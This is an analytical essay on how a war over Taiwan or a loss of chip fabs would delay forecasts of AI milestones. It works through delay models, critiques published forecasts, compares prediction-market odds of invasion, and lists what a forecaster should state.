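| Lasting production cut of 80% | 2.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years | 9 months |
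| Production loss of 80% that halves every two years | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Three-year halt, restart at the old level | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |

Destroying installed chips does the most harm just before the milestone, as the stock-cut formula implies, whereas a lasting production cut does the least harm then because most of the chips needed are already running. The last row exaggerates the damage from a late halt, because three months before the milestone the world has 84% of the chips required, and a developer would probably make up the difference by training for longer or serving fewer customers.

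With a 3% yearly risk, the lasting production cut delays the main milestone by about three months on average. Using the 2.3-year figure for every possible shock date would give nearly four months. For a milestone one year away, the average delay is 11 days. That is about nine times smaller, although the milestone is only five times nearer, because a shock before the milestone is less likely and would also cause a shorter delay.

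### Delays in the 2026 strike model

The 2026 model of strikes on national compute measures the same effect with real forecasts. It sets the effective compute needed for a system such as superintelligence and projects when the leading American and Chinese developers would reach that level. The baseline takes hardware growth from a published compute forecast and algorithmic progress from the AI Futures Project's model. The delay is how much later an alternative compute path reaches the same level.

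The alternative paths differ in what stops and for how long:

- A one-time loss of installed compute causes little delay, as noted earlier.
- A loss of chip supply, which removes over 90% of new compute for years, causes a far longer delay if it comes early. The delay then falls as the date of the shock gets closer to the milestone.
- A loss of both at once barely raises the peak delay. But the delay stays high for longer, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones.
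- A persistent loss, in which 90% of the installed compute disappears and then 90% of each month's additions, causes the longest delays.

In a comment elsewhere, the author gave figures for a developer that loses 90% of its present and future compute while chip supply also fails. Superintelligence is delayed by about 7.5 years if the shock comes early, and by about six months if training is almost finished. The author summarizes the delay across all the paths as roughly one to five years, and no path delays superintelligence by more than three years if the shock comes in the last year of development. The 7.5-year delay is an extreme case because it combines a severe loss with an early shock.

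Someone who quoted only one end of that range would badly misjudge the expected delay. Suppose the milestone is five years away, the yearly risk is 3%, and the delay falls evenly from 7.5 years to six months as the milestone gets closer. The expected delay is then about seven months. With 7.5 years for every date it would be 13 months, and with six months for every date it would be less than four weeks. (The 3% is borrowed from estimates for Taiwan, and a war confined to Taiwan would not remove 90% of the compute in American data centres.)

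In one variant of the model, a government pools compute by giving the leading developer 90% of the country's surviving compute and of everything built later, and the developer uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from the combined loss. If only the chip supply fails, the developer can end up with more compute than in the baseline and finish sooner, so D can be negative.

The results assume that governments or investors keep paying for the original building programme. The author expects private money for data centres to become scarce after an attack, which would lengthen the delays unless a government stepped in. The supply-only path applies to a fab loss. Its early peak matters to people who expect superintelligence in the mid-2030s, and its low end matters to people who expect it by 2028.

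### War as a yes-or-no event

The best-known attempt to include a war over Taiwan in an AI forecast is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). The exchange about replacing TSMC began with this paper, which was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest that asked for the probability of such AI by 2043. It multiplies ten conditional probabilities, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a depression, to get 0.4%, without calculating a delay.

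One of the ten is the chance that war doesn't derail progress. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war pushes transformative AI past 2042 at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment, which leaves a 70% chance of no derailment.

The 40% is based on other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records in tournaments, gave a median probability of 14% for a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. Assuming constant risk, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this to 26% over ten years and 36% over fifteen. They also used polls of international relations experts, in which about 8% expected a conflict in the coming year. Treating that share as a yearly probability gives 71% over fifteen years, but the share of experts who predict an event is not the probability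 that it happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards the lower forecasts, with around 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then raised the total because they thought progress towards AGI would make war more likely.

The 75% is harder to defend, because it depends on an unstated delay and an unstated distribution of arrival dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AI came by the deadline, it would more likely than not come in the final five years. Suppose all such arrivals were spread evenly over 2038–2042. An earlier war that delayed them by D years would then push a fraction D/5 of them past the deadline, up to 100%. That fraction is 40% for a two-year delay, 75% for 3.75 years and 100% for six years. But if the arrivals were spread evenly over the twenty years from 2023, a 3.75-year delay would push at most 19% of them past the deadline, and the chance of no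 derailment would be at least 92% instead of 70%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge the problem in a note. A war derails the forecast only if it comes well before the milestone, so they advise readers who expect transformative AI within five or ten years to reduce the odds of derailment substantially. Many forecasters now expect transformative AI within that time.

The yes-or-no treatment also discards the size of the delay. A war that moves the milestone from 2035 to 2041 doesn't count as a derailment, while one that moves it from December 2042 to January 2043 counts as much as one that moves it to 2080. The 70% applies to only one deadline. Someone who wants the probability for 2035 or 2050 needs the delay and the arrival dates, which the estimate doesn't contain.

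This mattered little for the contest question, because removing the war factor would have raised the overall estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. The method is a bigger problem when someone reuses the 70% in a forecast with a different date.

### What published forecasts assume about Taiwan

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes forecasters for not telling readers when their models leave out outside shocks, or how likely those shocks are. It doesn't object to leaving them out. Its main example is the AI Futures Project, whose "all-things-considered" forecasts did not mention a conflict over Taiwan. It also asks for forecasts of AI progress given a war, and notes that the few existing discussions are more than two years old.

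Kokotajlo replied to the post, but on a different point. He thought the post misrepresented his dates, and the text was then corrected to say that only some of the group's forecasters had medians for superintelligence in the 2030s. The correction matters because the post advises readers who are confident of superintelligence before 2030 to give its argument less weight.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, says that the project's forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government slowing it down. The forecasters admit that they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. They decided that a conditional forecast was more informative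 than guessing how likely each kind of slowdown was.

This is an improvement, though it doesn't quite cover a fab loss. Most readers would take "as fast as technically feasible" to exclude a war, but on a stricter reading, a world without Taiwan's fabs could still meet the condition by going as fast as its remaining chips allowed. The November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is instead conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress substantially. An invasion for reasons unrelated to AI would slow progress unintentionally, so the forecast arguably includes the possibility of such a war.

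The expected delay has to be added to the mean of a forecast that assumes no war, but adding it to a forecast that already allows for war counts the same risk twice. One version of the timelines forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, for instance, included a judgement-based adjustment for geopolitics and other factors.

### How likely a conflict is

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents on the dollar roughly means a 13% chance. In early January 2026, traders on Polymarket, the largest of these markets, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of the year at 13%, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026). By 8 May it was 7%, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). For an invasion by the end of 2027,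 the figure on 16 June was 15.5%, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). Traders on Manifold, another site, put the chance at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030 when *Taiwan war timelines* came out around the start of 2026.

These figures cover periods of different lengths. The last column of the table converts each into the constant yearly risk that would produce it.

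| Estimate | Event | Probability | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with 100 or more deaths within five years | 14% | 3% |
| Polymarket, January 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 13% | 13% |
| Manifold, around the start of 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% | 12% |
| Manifold, around the start of 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 37% | 11% |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 7% | 11% |
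| Polymarket, June 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 15.5% | 10% |

Most of the apparent drop between January and May came from the passage of time. At constant risk, a 13% chance of an invasion during the year would have fallen to about 9% by 8 May, because a third of the year had passed without one.

The markets' yearly risk is three to four times the superforecasters', even though an invasion is a narrower event than a conflict with 100 deaths. Some of the gap may reflect five years of Chinese military preparation, and some is probably bias. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that prices near zero are easy to distort, because at a price of 5% every dollar from a buyer needs $19 from a seller. Sellers also give up the interest they could earn elsewhere, which was about 5% a year in 2023. *Taiwan war timelines* describes Manifold's 22% as a bit high and reports a bet on that view.

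American officials also seem less worried than the markets about the next year. Strom (2026), in *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term*, cites a Reuters report of 1 October that they consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely. They point to delays in military readiness during Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign and to Beijing's wish to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. Strom expects the lower risk to last until 2030, but the officials' reasons don't imply that, because both could stop applying after the election.

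An annual invasion probability of 3% to 10% therefore seems reasonable, with the low end more suitable for 2027. Over five years, this gives a 14% to 41% chance of an invasion. For the lasting 80% production cut, the expected delay to the main milestone is about three months at the low end and nearly ten months at the high end.

A constant rate of war may still be the wrong assumption. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that advanced AI makes war more likely, wars will tend to come shortly before the milestone. A war at that point delays the milestone less than an earlier war would if it only stops chip production, but more if it also destroys data centres.

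The chance of an invasion also differs from the chance of losing the fabs. An invasion would probably stop all production. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned that it would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. But a blockade could stop the fabs without an invasion, and *Taiwan war timelines* says the Manifold questions probably don't count blockades. In May 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 35% chance of a blockade by 2030 and a 29% chance of an invasion. A forecaster can't add these percentages because the two events overlap, and the likely losses from each differ.

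### What a forecaster should state

Five things are enough for someone else to check a forecast that includes a fab loss:

- The quantity hit, such as installed chips, chip production or price-performance, and whether it belongs to the world or to one developer.
- The size of the loss on the day of the shock.
- The recovery rule, meaning how long the loss lasts and whether the path then returns to the baseline or only to the old growth rate.
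- The date of the shock, or a probability for each year.
- The total probability that it comes before the milestone, and whether the baseline forecast already includes it.

For the running example, a complete statement might read: "Each year there is a 3% chance that world production of AI chips falls by 80% and then doubles annually from the lower level. In the baseline, which excludes this shock, the world reaches 3,200 units in five years." From those two sentences, another forecaster can work out that a shock today would delay reaching 3,200 units by 2.3 years, that a shock in four years would delay it by 1.6 years, and that the risk moves the mean date back by about three months but does not change the median. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is 10%, or that production would catch up, can change that one number or rule and see how much of the disagreement it accounts for.
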